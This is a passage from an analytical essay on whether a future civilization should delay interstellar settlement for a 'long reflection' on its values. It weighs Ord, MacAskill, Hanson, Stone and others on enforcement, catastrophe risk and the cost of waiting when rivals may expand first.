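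However, standard probability theory runs into trouble with the comparison with π, because it assumes that people already see everything that follows from their beliefs. An ideal reasoner would therefore know every digit without calculating. Much of moral reflection consists of working out what follows from beliefs one already has. The theorem that free information never hurts was meant for observations, and extending it to reasoning, which can go wrong, takes further argument.

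Anti-realists can read the 0.6 as the chance that they would still endorse their present plan after ideal reflection. That is a claim about psychology, so it can have an ordinary probability. But if equally good ways of reflecting could lead people to different conclusions, there is no single prediction to make.

If the probabilities of the known theories add up to one, they also leave no room for ideas that nobody has had yet. Suppose a civilization reserves 30% for such ideas and divides the rest in the old proportions, 42% for plan A and 28% for plan B. If both plans are worth only 10 when some unknown view is right, launching plan A now is worth 47.8. If reflection only found the unknown view in half the cases where it was right, waiting would be worth 61.3 and would justify a risk of up to 22%. So admitting ignorance can strengthen the case for waiting. But there is very little evidence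 for the 30%, and even less for the chance of finding such a view.

A civilization may not need to know the exact probability that its present values are right to decide whether to wait. Suppose waiting carries a 1% risk in total and a launch with the wrong values is worth a tenth as much as one with the right values. Waiting is then worthwhile if reflection raises the chance of having the right values by about 0.2 percentage points from a starting chance of 10%, or by about one point from 90%. Someone who knows only that the starting chance is between 10% and 90% can still conclude that a gain of two points would justify the wait.

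An estimate of the gain itself is harder to do without, because waiting might lower the chance rather than raise it. Suppose people agree on the starting chance of 0.6 but know only that ten thousand years could lower it by up to five percentage points or raise it by up to fifteen. Before accounting for any risk, waiting is then worth between 59.5 and 77.5, compared with 64 for launching now. Someone who compared worst cases would launch, while someone who compared best cases would wait.

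## The long reflection as a plan for waiting

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a plan for waiting called the long reflection. People would bring the gravest risks under control, then work out what they want from the future, and only then take steps they couldn't reverse. Settling other stars is the standard example of such a step.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compares the first phase to putting out fires and fitting alarms and sprinklers. The goal is existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. If that rate continued, a civilization would have about one chance in 80 million of surviving ten thousand years of reflection, so safety has to come first.

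*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gathers early statements of the idea. In one from 2018, MacAskill imagines ten billion people, with far more intelligence and knowledge than anyone has now, spending ten thousand years debating what is of value. He compares this to the few minutes or more that a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. The comparison slightly understates the time involved, because if civilization lasts a billion years, ten thousand years is like seven hours in an eighty-year life.

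*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the long reflection, quotes Ord's hope for a "final answer" about which future would be best. If there is no moral truth, he would accept whatever people would converge on after ideal reflection, and if they wouldn't converge, the best available compromise. He thinks people can act before they have the answer, as long as they are confident enough in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might lock something in.

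MacAskill has since loosened the plan. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he presents the long reflection as one version of a more general goal, a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Such a society would be rich, safe and good at avoiding war, and it would arrange its debates so that better arguments tended to win. It might not need a separate era of philosophy, but it would have to keep its options open, so somebody would still have to stop irreversible launches.

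### How long it would last

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the plan's harshest critics, collected proposed durations in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021): Ord's "centuries (or more)", a suggestion of perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the writer Wei Dai's "thousands or millions", and a remark by MacAskill that it might take a million years. A more recent blog post, *For A Deep Reflection*, argues that AI may eventually do more reflection in a few years than people could in a thousand.

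| Length | Who suggests it | Share of reachable volume lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years ("a few") | *For A Deep Reflection* | 1 part in 1.1 billion |
| 500 years ("centuries") | Ord | 1 part in 11 million |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill | 1 part in 550,000 |
| 1 million years | MacAskill | 1 part in 5,500 |

These lengths aren't estimates of how long moral inquiry takes, and even the longest pause would lose very little. Length matters much more for enforcement, since a longer pause means restraining more people for longer.

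### What people could do meanwhile

Ord says that life, and progress in most fields, would carry on during the long reflection. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else. He would allow even longer for decisions about other galaxies. His guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, perhaps by requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others.

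MacAskill's 2018 version sounds stricter. People would do little about moving to the stars and would avoid building civilization in one particular way. He would welcome anything that is good on almost every moral view, such as greater empathy and better knowledge of the world. AI systems could supply arguments and even new kinds of moral experience, but he wants people to make the final judgements, or to hand them over only gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

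Neither Ord nor MacAskill seems to have said whether people could settle the rest of the solar system during the long reflection. Ord's principle would presumably allow a Mars base that its founders could close or reform. MacAskill has reason to be warier because, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he worries that settling space soon could itself lock in values. The article says his concern is that the first settlers' laws and distribution of power might determine who gets to use other worlds.

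Settling the solar system would also make a ban on interstellar launches harder to enforce, since every settlement with its own heavy industry could build a launcher. However, signals reach the planets within hours, so inspectors could monitor settlers and argue with them, which they couldn't do with a colony in another galaxy. Allowing settlements under joint inspection seems the most natural reading of the plan, but someone who fears lock-in by the first arrivals could reasonably reject it.

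### Keeping everyone at home

The ban has to bind everybody, because one self-replicating probe could be enough to settle a galaxy. Suppose 1,000 groups are able to launch one. For a 99% chance that none does so in ten thousand years, each group's chance of launching must be no more than about one in a billion per year. The best argument for a short reflection is probably that it relaxes this limit. If AI shortened the reflection to ten years, a chance of about one in a million per year would be low enough.

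Launches would be hard to hide at first. A 15-tonne fusion probe travelling at 80% of light speed, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, has as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in about a year and a half. Their 5-kilogram antimatter probe has less than two days' worth, even at 99% of light speed. Both amounts would be trivial for a civilization that had captured most of the Sun's output, and inspectors would have to find small launchers among a great deal of legitimate industry. As technology improved over the centuries that are supposed to make people wiser, the ban would become harder to enforce.

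Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the pause could survive self-interest. If everyone knows that breaking it pays, everyone expects it to fail, and that expectation gives them another reason to break it. The argument is right if launching first is better for a group than a completed reflection. Otherwise the outcome depends on trust. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 10, launching first at 8 and losing the race at 2. If there is a chance $q$ that somebody else will break the ban, obeying it is worth

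$$10(1-q)+2q=10-8q$$

which is better than 8 as long as $q$ is below a quarter. If launching first were worth 12, the group would break the ban however much it trusted the others. Enforcement can therefore work by reassuring people as well as by threatening them, but only with groups that would prefer to see the reflection finished. A group that is certain it already has the answer isn't one of them.

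Stocker also asks why 500 generations should sacrifice their interests for remote descendants. Most of them would lose little if the ban covered only launches to distant stars and galaxies, because such launches would do almost nothing for anyone then alive. They would lose much more if the ban also stopped people from redesigning their minds or living for thousands of years, both of which Stocker thinks the reflection would have to consider first.

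The same authorities would have to protect open debate, including arguments for ending the ban. Someone who publicly argues for launching tomorrow is taking part in the debate that the reflection requires. If she starts collecting antimatter, she is preparing to break the ban, and the authorities would have to stop her while still letting her make her case.

Deciding who counts as part of the debate is also hard. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that people who enjoy reflecting will conclude that everyone who disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough. It also notes that most people had no part in the Renaissance, so Ord's comparison doesn't show how humanity as a whole would make such a decision.

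### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill acknowledges what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech, to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. A Happier World, a video series on his book, accepts this paradox. Ord describes the same tension and suggests constitutions as a model, since they usually allow amendments but make them very difficult.

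Free speech is an easy case, because it helps people notice their mistakes. In a harder case that Stocker raises, removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to examine, but the plan requires security first, so people would have to answer it before the reflection started. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* sets out the more general argument that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may make no sense.

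Some philosophical work has to happen before the second stage. A reviewer of Ord's book notes that people need to answer several philosophical questions to know which risks to reduce. Ord accepts that people should work on urgent ethical questions while they are still making the world safe.

The only part of the plan that survives is the rule that the decisions hardest to undo should be put off longest. By that rule, creating a world government is usually less worrying than launching probes, since people have overthrown many governments and nobody could recall a distant colony. But this holds only for familiar kinds of government. If AI systems enforced the ban on expansion according to a fixed constitution, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, the ban might last as long as the colonies would.

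Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, raises a different objection. He argues that if careful and modest philosophers end up in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The danger is that things go wrong before such people gain control, and promising a reflection afterwards does nothing to prevent that. MichaelA uses similar reasoning to defend the plan, arguing that a humanity that had achieved existential security would probably have learned on the way how to stop small groups from doing irreversible damage. This is plausible, but it makes enforcement part of the safety problem, so assuming safety does not solve it.

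### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks the plan would take far more control than its supporters realise. Ordinary life is full of changes that would be too hard to reverse. People's choices tend to shift in the same direction, and within a few decades this produces a different society. He argues that preventing all such change for centuries would require much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government. People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

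Some defenders reply that the plan can allow many changes that would be expensive to reverse, as long as it forbids those that are irreversible in principle. Hanson treats reversibility as a matter of cost, so that if people are willing to pay enough, perhaps only extinction is truly irreversible. Settlers who had passed out of range are another case, because cosmology implies that no expense could bring them back. A ban on launches can therefore be much narrower than the freeze Hanson describes.

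But a narrow ban might not produce much reflection. Fashion, trade, migration and politics would go on changing people's values for ten thousand years, and philosophy would be only one influence among many. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in moral change so far. If he is right, the civilization would launch with whatever values it happened to have by then. A broader pause could give deliberation more influence, but it would need a world government. Supporters have not yet described a pause that is narrow enough to be safe and strong enough to improve people's values.

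In the same essay, Hanson argues that powers strong enough to promote reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could themselves fix values permanently. He complains that MacAskill ignores this risk while favouring regulations such as a limit on any single country's population, meant to stop one culture from overwhelming the rest. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under open competition, though he concedes that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

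Part of the disagreement is about what kind of future would be good, rather than about world government. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by software copies of human brains, many of whom work extremely long hours and are content to do so. Several defenders of the long reflection find that future horrifying, and say that Hanson objects to their plan because he doesn't much mind if the future departs from present values. Hanson answers that he does have values, and that the world he describes contains a great deal of what he values, probably more than today's world does. He would prefer that world, even with no constraints, to a reflection that never ended.

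Someone who wants present values to steer the future has a reason to pause competition, but the point of reflecting is that present values may be wrong. If she would reject a conclusion because it shocked her, she wants to preserve her values rather than examine them. Hanson also needs a reason to expect competition to favour what is worth having, since an efficient way of life could be miserable.

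### Whether a safe world would reason well

Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, argued in 2022 that a long pause could damage the thinking it was meant to protect. Historically, societies that misunderstood the world suffered for it in war, and firms that understand it still do better in commerce. Engineering also trains people to follow a chain of logic and raises the status of those who can. Without such pressures, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable, flattering or dangerous to question. Larks adds that if the economy stopped growing, people could get ahead only at each other's expense and would use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

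Larks offers this as a warning about how people might carry out the plan, and admits that the plan doesn't clearly rule out growth. Ord's statement that progress would continue is a good reply for the first few thousand years. If energy use grew by 1% a year, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. A reflection lasting centuries needn't run into that limit, but one lasting ten thousand years would. Settling other stars would only postpone the problem, because steady percentage growth soon outruns the volume within reach, which grows with the cube of time.

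Larks's history does not fit moral questions well, and those are the questions a pause is meant to settle. War and trade punished false beliefs about gunpowder and navigation much more reliably than false beliefs about whether one person could own another, and slavery made many traders rich. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that habits of careful thought carry over from physics to ethics. They may, but many good engineers have served terrible causes.

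Stocker's version of the worry is more convincing. Philosophers work from the problems and pressures around them, so a secure society might produce bland philosophy and be blind to its own wrongs, as Aristotle was to slavery. If the society had reached safety by creating and deleting trillions of digital minds, its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those minds didn't matter. People also tend to form their deepest moral commitments in response to urgent injustices, and a world that had dealt with its emergencies would have fewer such injustices. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* concludes that people should reflect while they expand, so that experience can correct them.

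### Stagnation that ends and stagnation that doesn't

Even a million years of stagnation hardly matters on this scale if it eventually ends, but permanent stagnation could lose nearly everything, at least for someone who thinks value keeps growing with the number of galaxies. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger if the pause is likely to be permanent than if it would only last a long time.

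Suppose a proposal to end the pause comes up once a century. If it always has a 1% chance of passing, the pause lasts ten thousand years on average and is practically certain to end. Even at one in 10,000, the average is only a million years. But suppose the chance starts at 10% and halves every century as people grow attached to the world they know. The chance that the pause never ends is then

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2^{k}}\right)\approx 0.81$$

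A pause that looks easy to end in its first century can still be permanent if ending it becomes harder over time.

Ord's supermajority rule could make this worse. If two-thirds of people have to approve a launch, slightly more than a third can block it indefinitely. One remedy is to require a supermajority to continue the ban after a fixed period. But a known end date would encourage every group to have launchers ready by then. To avoid a race, the groups would have to agree in advance on how to divide the galaxies if they still disagreed about ethics. MacAskill has raised the idea of an equal division followed by trade. He guessed that each person might get a thousand galaxies, though Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies would give ten billion people two each.

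A permanent pause could begin without anyone noticing. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity could follow a bad path for millions of years and never turn back, even though it could do so at any time. He doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because there is no moment at which humanity's potential disappears. Institutions built to watch for sudden disasters could easily miss such a pause.

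### How anyone could tell that reflection was working

Agreement alone is poor evidence, since people might agree because dissent had become unpleasant. *Reading List Preview* points out that without some prior idea of what better morals look like, people can see that morals have changed but can't tell whether the change is progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that people are poor judges of their own competence at philosophy, so their confidence is weak evidence too.

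Agreement between groups that had no contact would be better evidence. If ten isolated societies each chose between two plans at random, they would all choose the same one only about once in 500 times. A bias shared by all humans could still explain their agreement, so the societies would need to differ as much as possible in how they lived and perhaps in how they thought. MacAskill says that if very well-informed people still disagreed after a vast amount of time, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a moral truth.

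People could also track how often they met a new argument. The statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has been seen only once. If independent groups had raised 10,000 objections to a plan, and 200 of them had come up only once, about 2% of further objections would probably be new. A falling percentage would suggest that the groups were running out of new objections. People still wouldn't know whether the objections not yet raised included the one that mattered, and the estimate would be misleading if the groups had all read the same books.

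Ord's standard for the debate suggests a more direct test. Its conclusions should be ones people would still accept in a thousand years, not just a settlement between today's powers. Conclusions based on good arguments shouldn't change whenever the balance of power does. Historians of the reflection could check whether its conclusions had changed in this way, and whether the people in charge had ever lost something they wanted to keep because of the inquiry.

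## Catastrophe while waiting and catastrophe from spreading out

A civilization that delays expansion to reflect on its values might die before it finishes. With only one home, it can lose everything in a single event, and many people think this is reason enough to settle space early. Others think that settling many star systems would make a catastrophe that destroys them all almost certain. Both could be right, because extra homes protect against some dangers and increase others.

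### One home or several

Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that life on Earth forms a single system, and that a single thing is always more fragile than several. Suppose each home independently has a 10% chance of destruction per century, and survivors can resettle any home that is lost. A civilization with one home has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand years. With two homes, the chance of losing both in the same century is 1%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand years is 37%. With three homes, the chance of lasting that long is 90%.

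No fixed number of homes is enough forever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from the fact that anything with a constant risk of dying will almost certainly die in the end. They show that it still has some chance of surviving indefinitely if it keeps copying itself, and that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time. If each of $n_t$ homes has an independent chance $\mu$ of destruction in century $t$, the chance that at least one always survives is

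$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\mu^{\,n_t}\right)$$

This probability stays above zero if $n_t$ eventually exceeds $c\ln t$ for some constant $c$ greater than $1/\ln(1/\mu)$. If each home faces a 10% risk per century, a civilization could begin with two homes and add two more in the 10th century, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. After ten billion years it would have 18 homes and about a 90% chance of never losing all of them in the same century.

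Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely: being many, which natural selection relies on, and being smart, which a single civilization has to rely on. A civilization that waits at home must therefore foresee every fatal danger in time to survive.

### How fast the danger builds up

Natural disasters are a reason to settle space eventually, but they are too rare to be a reason to hurry. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that puts the yearly chance of an asteroid impact that kills everyone at one in 100 million, and notes that the largest volcanic eruptions may be about twice as likely. He concludes that people can survive on Earth for only a tiny fraction of the time it stays habitable. But at one in 100 million a year, they would last 100 million years on average, and the risk over a ten-thousand-year wait would be one in 10,000.

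Dangers that people create could be much greater. An annual risk of one in a million, as in the earlier example, leaves a 99% chance of surviving ten thousand years. At one in 100,000 the chance is 90%, and at one in 10,000 it is 37%.

These figures assume that the danger returns every year. Other dangers belong to a single stage, such as the first years of building AI more capable than people. If that stage carries a 10% risk and nothing afterwards is dangerous, a civilization that then waits ten thousand years is as likely to survive as one that waits a hundred. If Ord's one-in-six risk for this century came only once, and the risk afterwards was one in a million a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years would be about 83%, compared with one in 80 million if the one-in-six risk repeated every century.

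The "time of perils" is the idea that humanity is passing through one unusually dangerous period. *Space settlement and the time of perils* responds to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that the danger will fall sharply afterwards and thinks settling space is unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction enough. If he is right about settlement, there is much less safety to gain from launching early. Suppose a hazard of one in 100,000 a year followed settlers wherever they went. Their chance of surviving the 2.5 million years it takes light to reach Andromeda would be about one in 70 billion, so launching probes to other galaxies would be nearly pointless at any date.

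### What distance protects against

Distance protects best against disasters confined to one place. An asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war could ruin Earth and leave settlers on another planet unharmed. A pandemic would have to travel with passengers, and a voyage of several months or years would give symptoms time to appear. An exploding star could harm several neighbouring star systems, so settlements would need to be farther apart to survive one.

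A hostile AI is different because it could send copies of itself by ship, or by radio to any settlement that runs the software it receives. Ćirković expects aggressive political or religious movements to spread between stars in a similar way, through signals and self-copying software rather than invasion. He offers this as a reason not to expect interstellar war, but it also means that distance is a poor defence against harmful ideologies. Settlers may also take the danger with them. If every settlement relies on the same flawed AI system, all of them could fail in the same way even without any contact between them.

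Settling more planets can reduce the risk from local disasters, but not from dangers that would reach every settlement. Suppose each planet faces a 9% risk per century from local disasters, and a 1% risk from shared dangers. With one settled planet, the total risk is about 10%. A second reduces it to 1.8% and a third to 1.07%, but no number of additional planets can bring it below 1%.

### War between settlements

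Ćirković was replying to a 2018 paper by Phil Torres, who argued that settling space would itself cause catastrophe. Torres expected settlers to evolve into many species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. These species would constantly fear one another and often fight, perhaps with weapons able to destroy whole galaxies.

Ćirković thinks such weapons are probably impossible. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The destruction would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the target plenty of time to prepare. He expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in ordinary interstellar wars, since attackers would have to move and supply their forces across light-years. Defenders who were losing could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Nobody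 would need to fight for resources while billions of undefended stars were available.

Ćirković is less convincing when he argues that minds no longer shaped by natural selection would no longer be aggressive. He admits that they could still disagree about goals and ideologies, and answers mainly by putting the burden of proof on Torres. But he is right that Torres treats all settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires. The delays reach thousands or millions of years only across the galaxy or between galaxies, which is the only case where he thinks some of Torres's predictions might follow.

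### Dangers that could spread through a galaxy

Ćirković's energy calculation doesn't cover disasters that draw their energy from whatever they reach. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists ten dangers that might end a civilization of any size, including several of this kind. Someone could release self-replicating machines programmed to attack any sign of technology. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance, might convert ordinary matter on contact. The most extreme example is vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its most stable state, a violent enough event could push a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, tearing apart all matter it reached.

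Stone's argument is that only one settlement has to start such a disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. (He thinks the likeliest motive is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy.) If $N$ independent systems each have a chance $p$ per year of starting one, the chance that it has happened after $t$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{Nt}\approx 1-e^{-Npt}$$

Suppose a billion systems each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per year. The chance of at least one disaster reaches 50% after about 700 years, and the chance of avoiding one for ten thousand years is about one in 22,000. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion years, each system's yearly chance would have to be below one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

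Stone would ban interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy safely. He remarks that his description of such a government is close to a description of God. It would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also need to know every way to cause a catastrophe, watch for all of them and be able to stop anyone who tried.

In a comment on Stone's post, Ord combined this danger with the backup argument. He supposed that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. The table extends his example to ten thousand years.

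| Settled planets | Risk of losing everything, per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 million | 63% | practically zero |

The safest number is about six. Ord calls the model overly simple and its inputs arbitrary, but many other inputs would also make the risk fall and then rise as the number grows.

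At the far end of the table, more settlements add nothing. If each of $N$ planets produces value $v$ per century and has a chance $q$ per century of destroying everyone, civilization lasts about $1/(Nq)$ centuries. The expected total is then

$$Nv\times\frac{1}{Nq}=\frac{v}{q}$$

and $N$ cancels. A larger civilization would live faster and die sooner. Ord suggests avoiding this by making most settlements incapable of starting such a disaster. They could contain only machines that harvest energy, for example, or people living in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside.

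### Whether the dangers are real

Stone guessed two probabilities for each of his ten dangers, one that it is physically possible and one that it would end a galactic civilization if someone started it. Treating these guesses as independent gives a 99.6% chance that at least one danger meets both conditions.

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, disputes most of the guesses that make this number so high. He thinks an advanced civilization could probably find and destroy hostile machines before they grew strong enough to threaten it. His best guess is that defence beats attack in space, partly because a distant attacker has to concentrate energy on a tiny target that can keep moving unpredictably. He doubts that social collapse, another item on the list, would spread from one system to all the others. He also points out that Stone's 50% for vacuum decay draws on a survey question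 about whether it is possible in principle. Respondents to the same survey gave a much lower probability that anyone could cause it.

If Finnveden is right about all of this, and we give the rest of the speculative physics the 1% that Stone calls conservative, the total falls to about 4%, plus whatever chance remains that someone could cause vacuum decay. But Stone suspects that he has named fewer than half of the real dangers, which would raise the total. In a follow-up post, he puts the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

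This uncertainty changes the calculation. MichaelStJules, another commenter, objects that Stone treats the risk as a series of independent draws. It may be more like repeatedly tossing a coin that might have heads on both sides. If there is a probability $\pi$ that no such danger exists, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,e^{-Npt}$$

If $\pi$ is 30%, the cumulative risk never exceeds 70%, however many systems people settle. Stone replies that a civilization would still need to know whether its coin lands heads always or only 99.9999999% of the time, and he doesn't see how it could find out.

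For someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of settled systems, even a small $\pi$ makes staying small forever a bad choice. If there is a 1% chance that the dangers are unreal, settling 100 billion systems is worth at least a billion times as much in expectation as keeping to one. But this is no reason to hurry, because Stone expects better theories of particle physics to show eventually whether vacuum decay is possible, and waiting even ten thousand years for them would lose almost none of the reachable volume. His argument is therefore a much stronger case for a delay than for a permanent ban, and the research needed is in physics as well as ethics.

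### Sending monitors with the settlers

A commenter called Buck thinks the title of Stone's post is probably wrong, because people could send AI systems along with the settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden agrees. Interstellar settlement is slow and difficult, so he expects very capable AI to be developed first and have plenty of time to find solutions, if people can make it safe. Stone hopes so too, but worries that technology could advance faster than wisdom. One hasty, self-replicating mission could start the expansion before the enforcing AI systems were ready.

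Jacob Watts suggests a limited monitor that watches for dangerous devices, immediately deletes anything irrelevant it has seen, and alerts others instead of using force. Stone likes the idea but asks whether help could arrive before someone triggered vacuum decay. Help from another star would take years, so the monitor would need the power to act on the spot. A monitor that powerful could do great harm if it had the wrong goals, and if every monitor had the same design, one flaw could affect them all.

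Monitoring also requires some delay, since the monitors have to leave with the first ships. Before launch, people would have to agree on what to forbid and learn to build a system that forbids only that. They could do both without deciding how to use the galaxies, so on this account a wide launch might be safe long before ten thousand years had passed.

### Whether probes could outrun a disaster

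In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jelle Donders suggested that fast probes could eliminate the risk of extinction. Two probes leaving in opposite directions near the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so nothing could catch both.

Dan Keys corrected him. Velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up. If each probe travels at 70% of light speed, their speed relative to each other is

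$$\frac{0.7+0.7}{1+0.7\times0.7}\approx0.94$$

or 94% of light speed. A disaster spreading at light speed could still reach both. Donders then revised his view: civilization might survive as a thin shell of probes racing outwards while the destruction consumed everything inside.

An early launch gains very little time against such a disaster. Suppose probes leave at 99% of light speed, and vacuum decay begins at home ten thousand years later. Ignoring the expansion of space, the decay catches the probes about 990,000 light-years out, less than halfway to Andromeda. Any settlement they establish on the way lasts less than their ten-thousand-year head start.

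The expansion of the universe eventually limits how far a disaster can spread. Keys and Donders accept an estimate that the two probes would pass permanently out of each other's reach after about 20 billion years. By Ord's figures, a light-speed disaster that began here ten billion years from now could reach only about a fifth of the volume that one beginning today could. This protects the last survivors of a very old civilization, but it offers no protection during the first billion years.

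Slower disasters are easier to escape. Machines that travel no faster than the probes can't catch the probes in flight, though they can attack once the settlers stop. The settlers' survival then depends on how well they can defend themselves. Stone originally expected attackers to win in the long run, since people can spend centuries building a country and destroy it in an hour. In his follow-up, he leans towards expecting defenders to win.

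Stone also argues in the follow-up that disaster becomes inevitable only when settlements are powerful, numerous and free to diverge, so removing any one of these conditions would help. Limiting how many stars each group may own could deny it the energy for the worst experiments, but someone stronger would have to enforce the limit. Identical AI systems could keep settlements from diverging, but any flaw in one system would be in all of them. Civilization could also keep the number of settlements low, or send only machines to gather resources. Stone doesn't choose among these remedies because he doesn't want to help lock in a particular plan.

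### A few settlements as insurance

The first few settlements provide most of the protection that comes from distance. In Ord's model, six planets are safer than a thousand, and in the example with shared dangers, the third home removes almost all of the remaining local risk. This weakens the case for a wide launch. In the earlier launch model, waiting was worthwhile only below a hazard rate of about 1 in 76,000 a year. If the rate were 1 in 50,000 and a few nearby settlements removed nine-tenths of the danger, the rate would fall to 1 in 500,000, and waiting would be better again.

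Nearby settlements also protect the reflection on values. If Earth were destroyed, people on Mars or around a neighbouring star could continue the debate with most of its records intact. A probe on its way to another galaxy would preserve only the plan it left with, and there might be nobody at home to send a correction.

A settlement isn't a backup until it can survive without supplies from Earth, which may take a long time. Stone notes that almost no disaster confined to one planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. Shelters on Earth might therefore be better insurance for the money in the early centuries. Ćirković accepts that refuges, food stores and DNA banks could prolong humanity's survival, but thinks people could do many of these things more efficiently in space.

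Each new settlement is also another place from which someone could launch probes. Stone describes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining Mars colony would be the point of no return, since its culture would drift away from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. Ćirković thinks it is naive to expect that a Mars colony would be more likely to lead to deadly conflict than life on Earth. Whoever is right about Mars, a settlement at a neighbouring star would be much harder to supervise, because inspectors from Earth would arrive years after hearing of a problem.

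Settlements inside the solar system may be enough protection during a wait of ten thousand years. The Sun will remain stable for far longer than that, so the settlements would protect against nearly all the dangers that distance can reduce, but they would give little protection against a hostile AI. Sending probes to a billion galaxies would give more only if the settlers could withstand the AI when it arrived, or if it never followed them.

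## What waiting costs when others may launch first

The case for waiting has mostly assumed that the galaxies will still be empty when the civilization is ready for them, but they may not be if somebody else launches first. How much the civilization loses by waiting then depends mainly on where the rival starts. If it waited ten thousand years, it would lose almost nothing to aliens a billion light-years away, but it could lose everything to a faction on the next planet.

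### A rival in a distant galaxy

Suppose two civilizations live a distance $D$ apart and expand at the same speed $v$, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they start together, they meet halfway. If one of them waits $T$ years, its frontier starts $vT$ behind, but both frontiers then close the extra gap. They meet only $T/2$ years later than they would have, and the meeting point is at a distance from the late starter's home of

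$$\frac{D}{2}-\frac{vT}{2}$$

So the boundary moves inward by half the distance the late starter could have covered during the wait. Away from the direct line between the two homes, the frontiers meet at a slant, so the boundary moves somewhat farther there. The expansion of space hardly affects this, because cosmic distances barely change in a million years.

If a civilization has rivals on every side, it ends up with a sphere of radius $R$, and waiting loses it about $3vT/2R$ of the sphere's volume, where $v$ is the speed of expansion and $T$ is the delay. If the radius is 500 million light-years and everyone travels close to the speed of light, a million-year delay moves the boundary in by 500,000 light-years, or 0.1% of the radius, and loses about 0.3% of the volume. A ten-thousand-year delay loses about 0.003%. This loss is about sixteen times the loss from receding galaxies, but still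 far less than the expected loss from a 1% risk of catastrophe.

The 500 million light-years is only an example, but one model suggests a range. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet one another. The model starts from two observations. The first is that humanity seems to have appeared early, given that some stars will last for trillions of years. This would make sense if grabby civilizations will soon fill the space where later species could have evolved. The second is that we see no enormous altered regions in the sky. If grabby civilizations exist, they probably expand at more than half the speed of light, because most of those near enough for us to see would then have already reached us.

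On these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that each civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their figure for the density of galaxies turns the counts into distances, and the formula above then gives the cost of waiting for ships close to light speed:

| Galaxies controlled | Radius (light-years) | Lost by waiting 10,000 years | Lost by waiting 1 million years |
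|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 million | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 500 million | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 30 million | 1.5 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Slower ships would not change the result much if the time until meeting stayed the same. The radius is then $v$ times that time, so $v$ cancels and the loss is one and a half times the delay divided by the time until meeting. In one of the paper's scenarios, the unluckiest 1% of civilizations meet their first neighbour within 6 million years. Even if rivals were that close on every side, the loss from waiting ten thousand years would be only about 0.25%.

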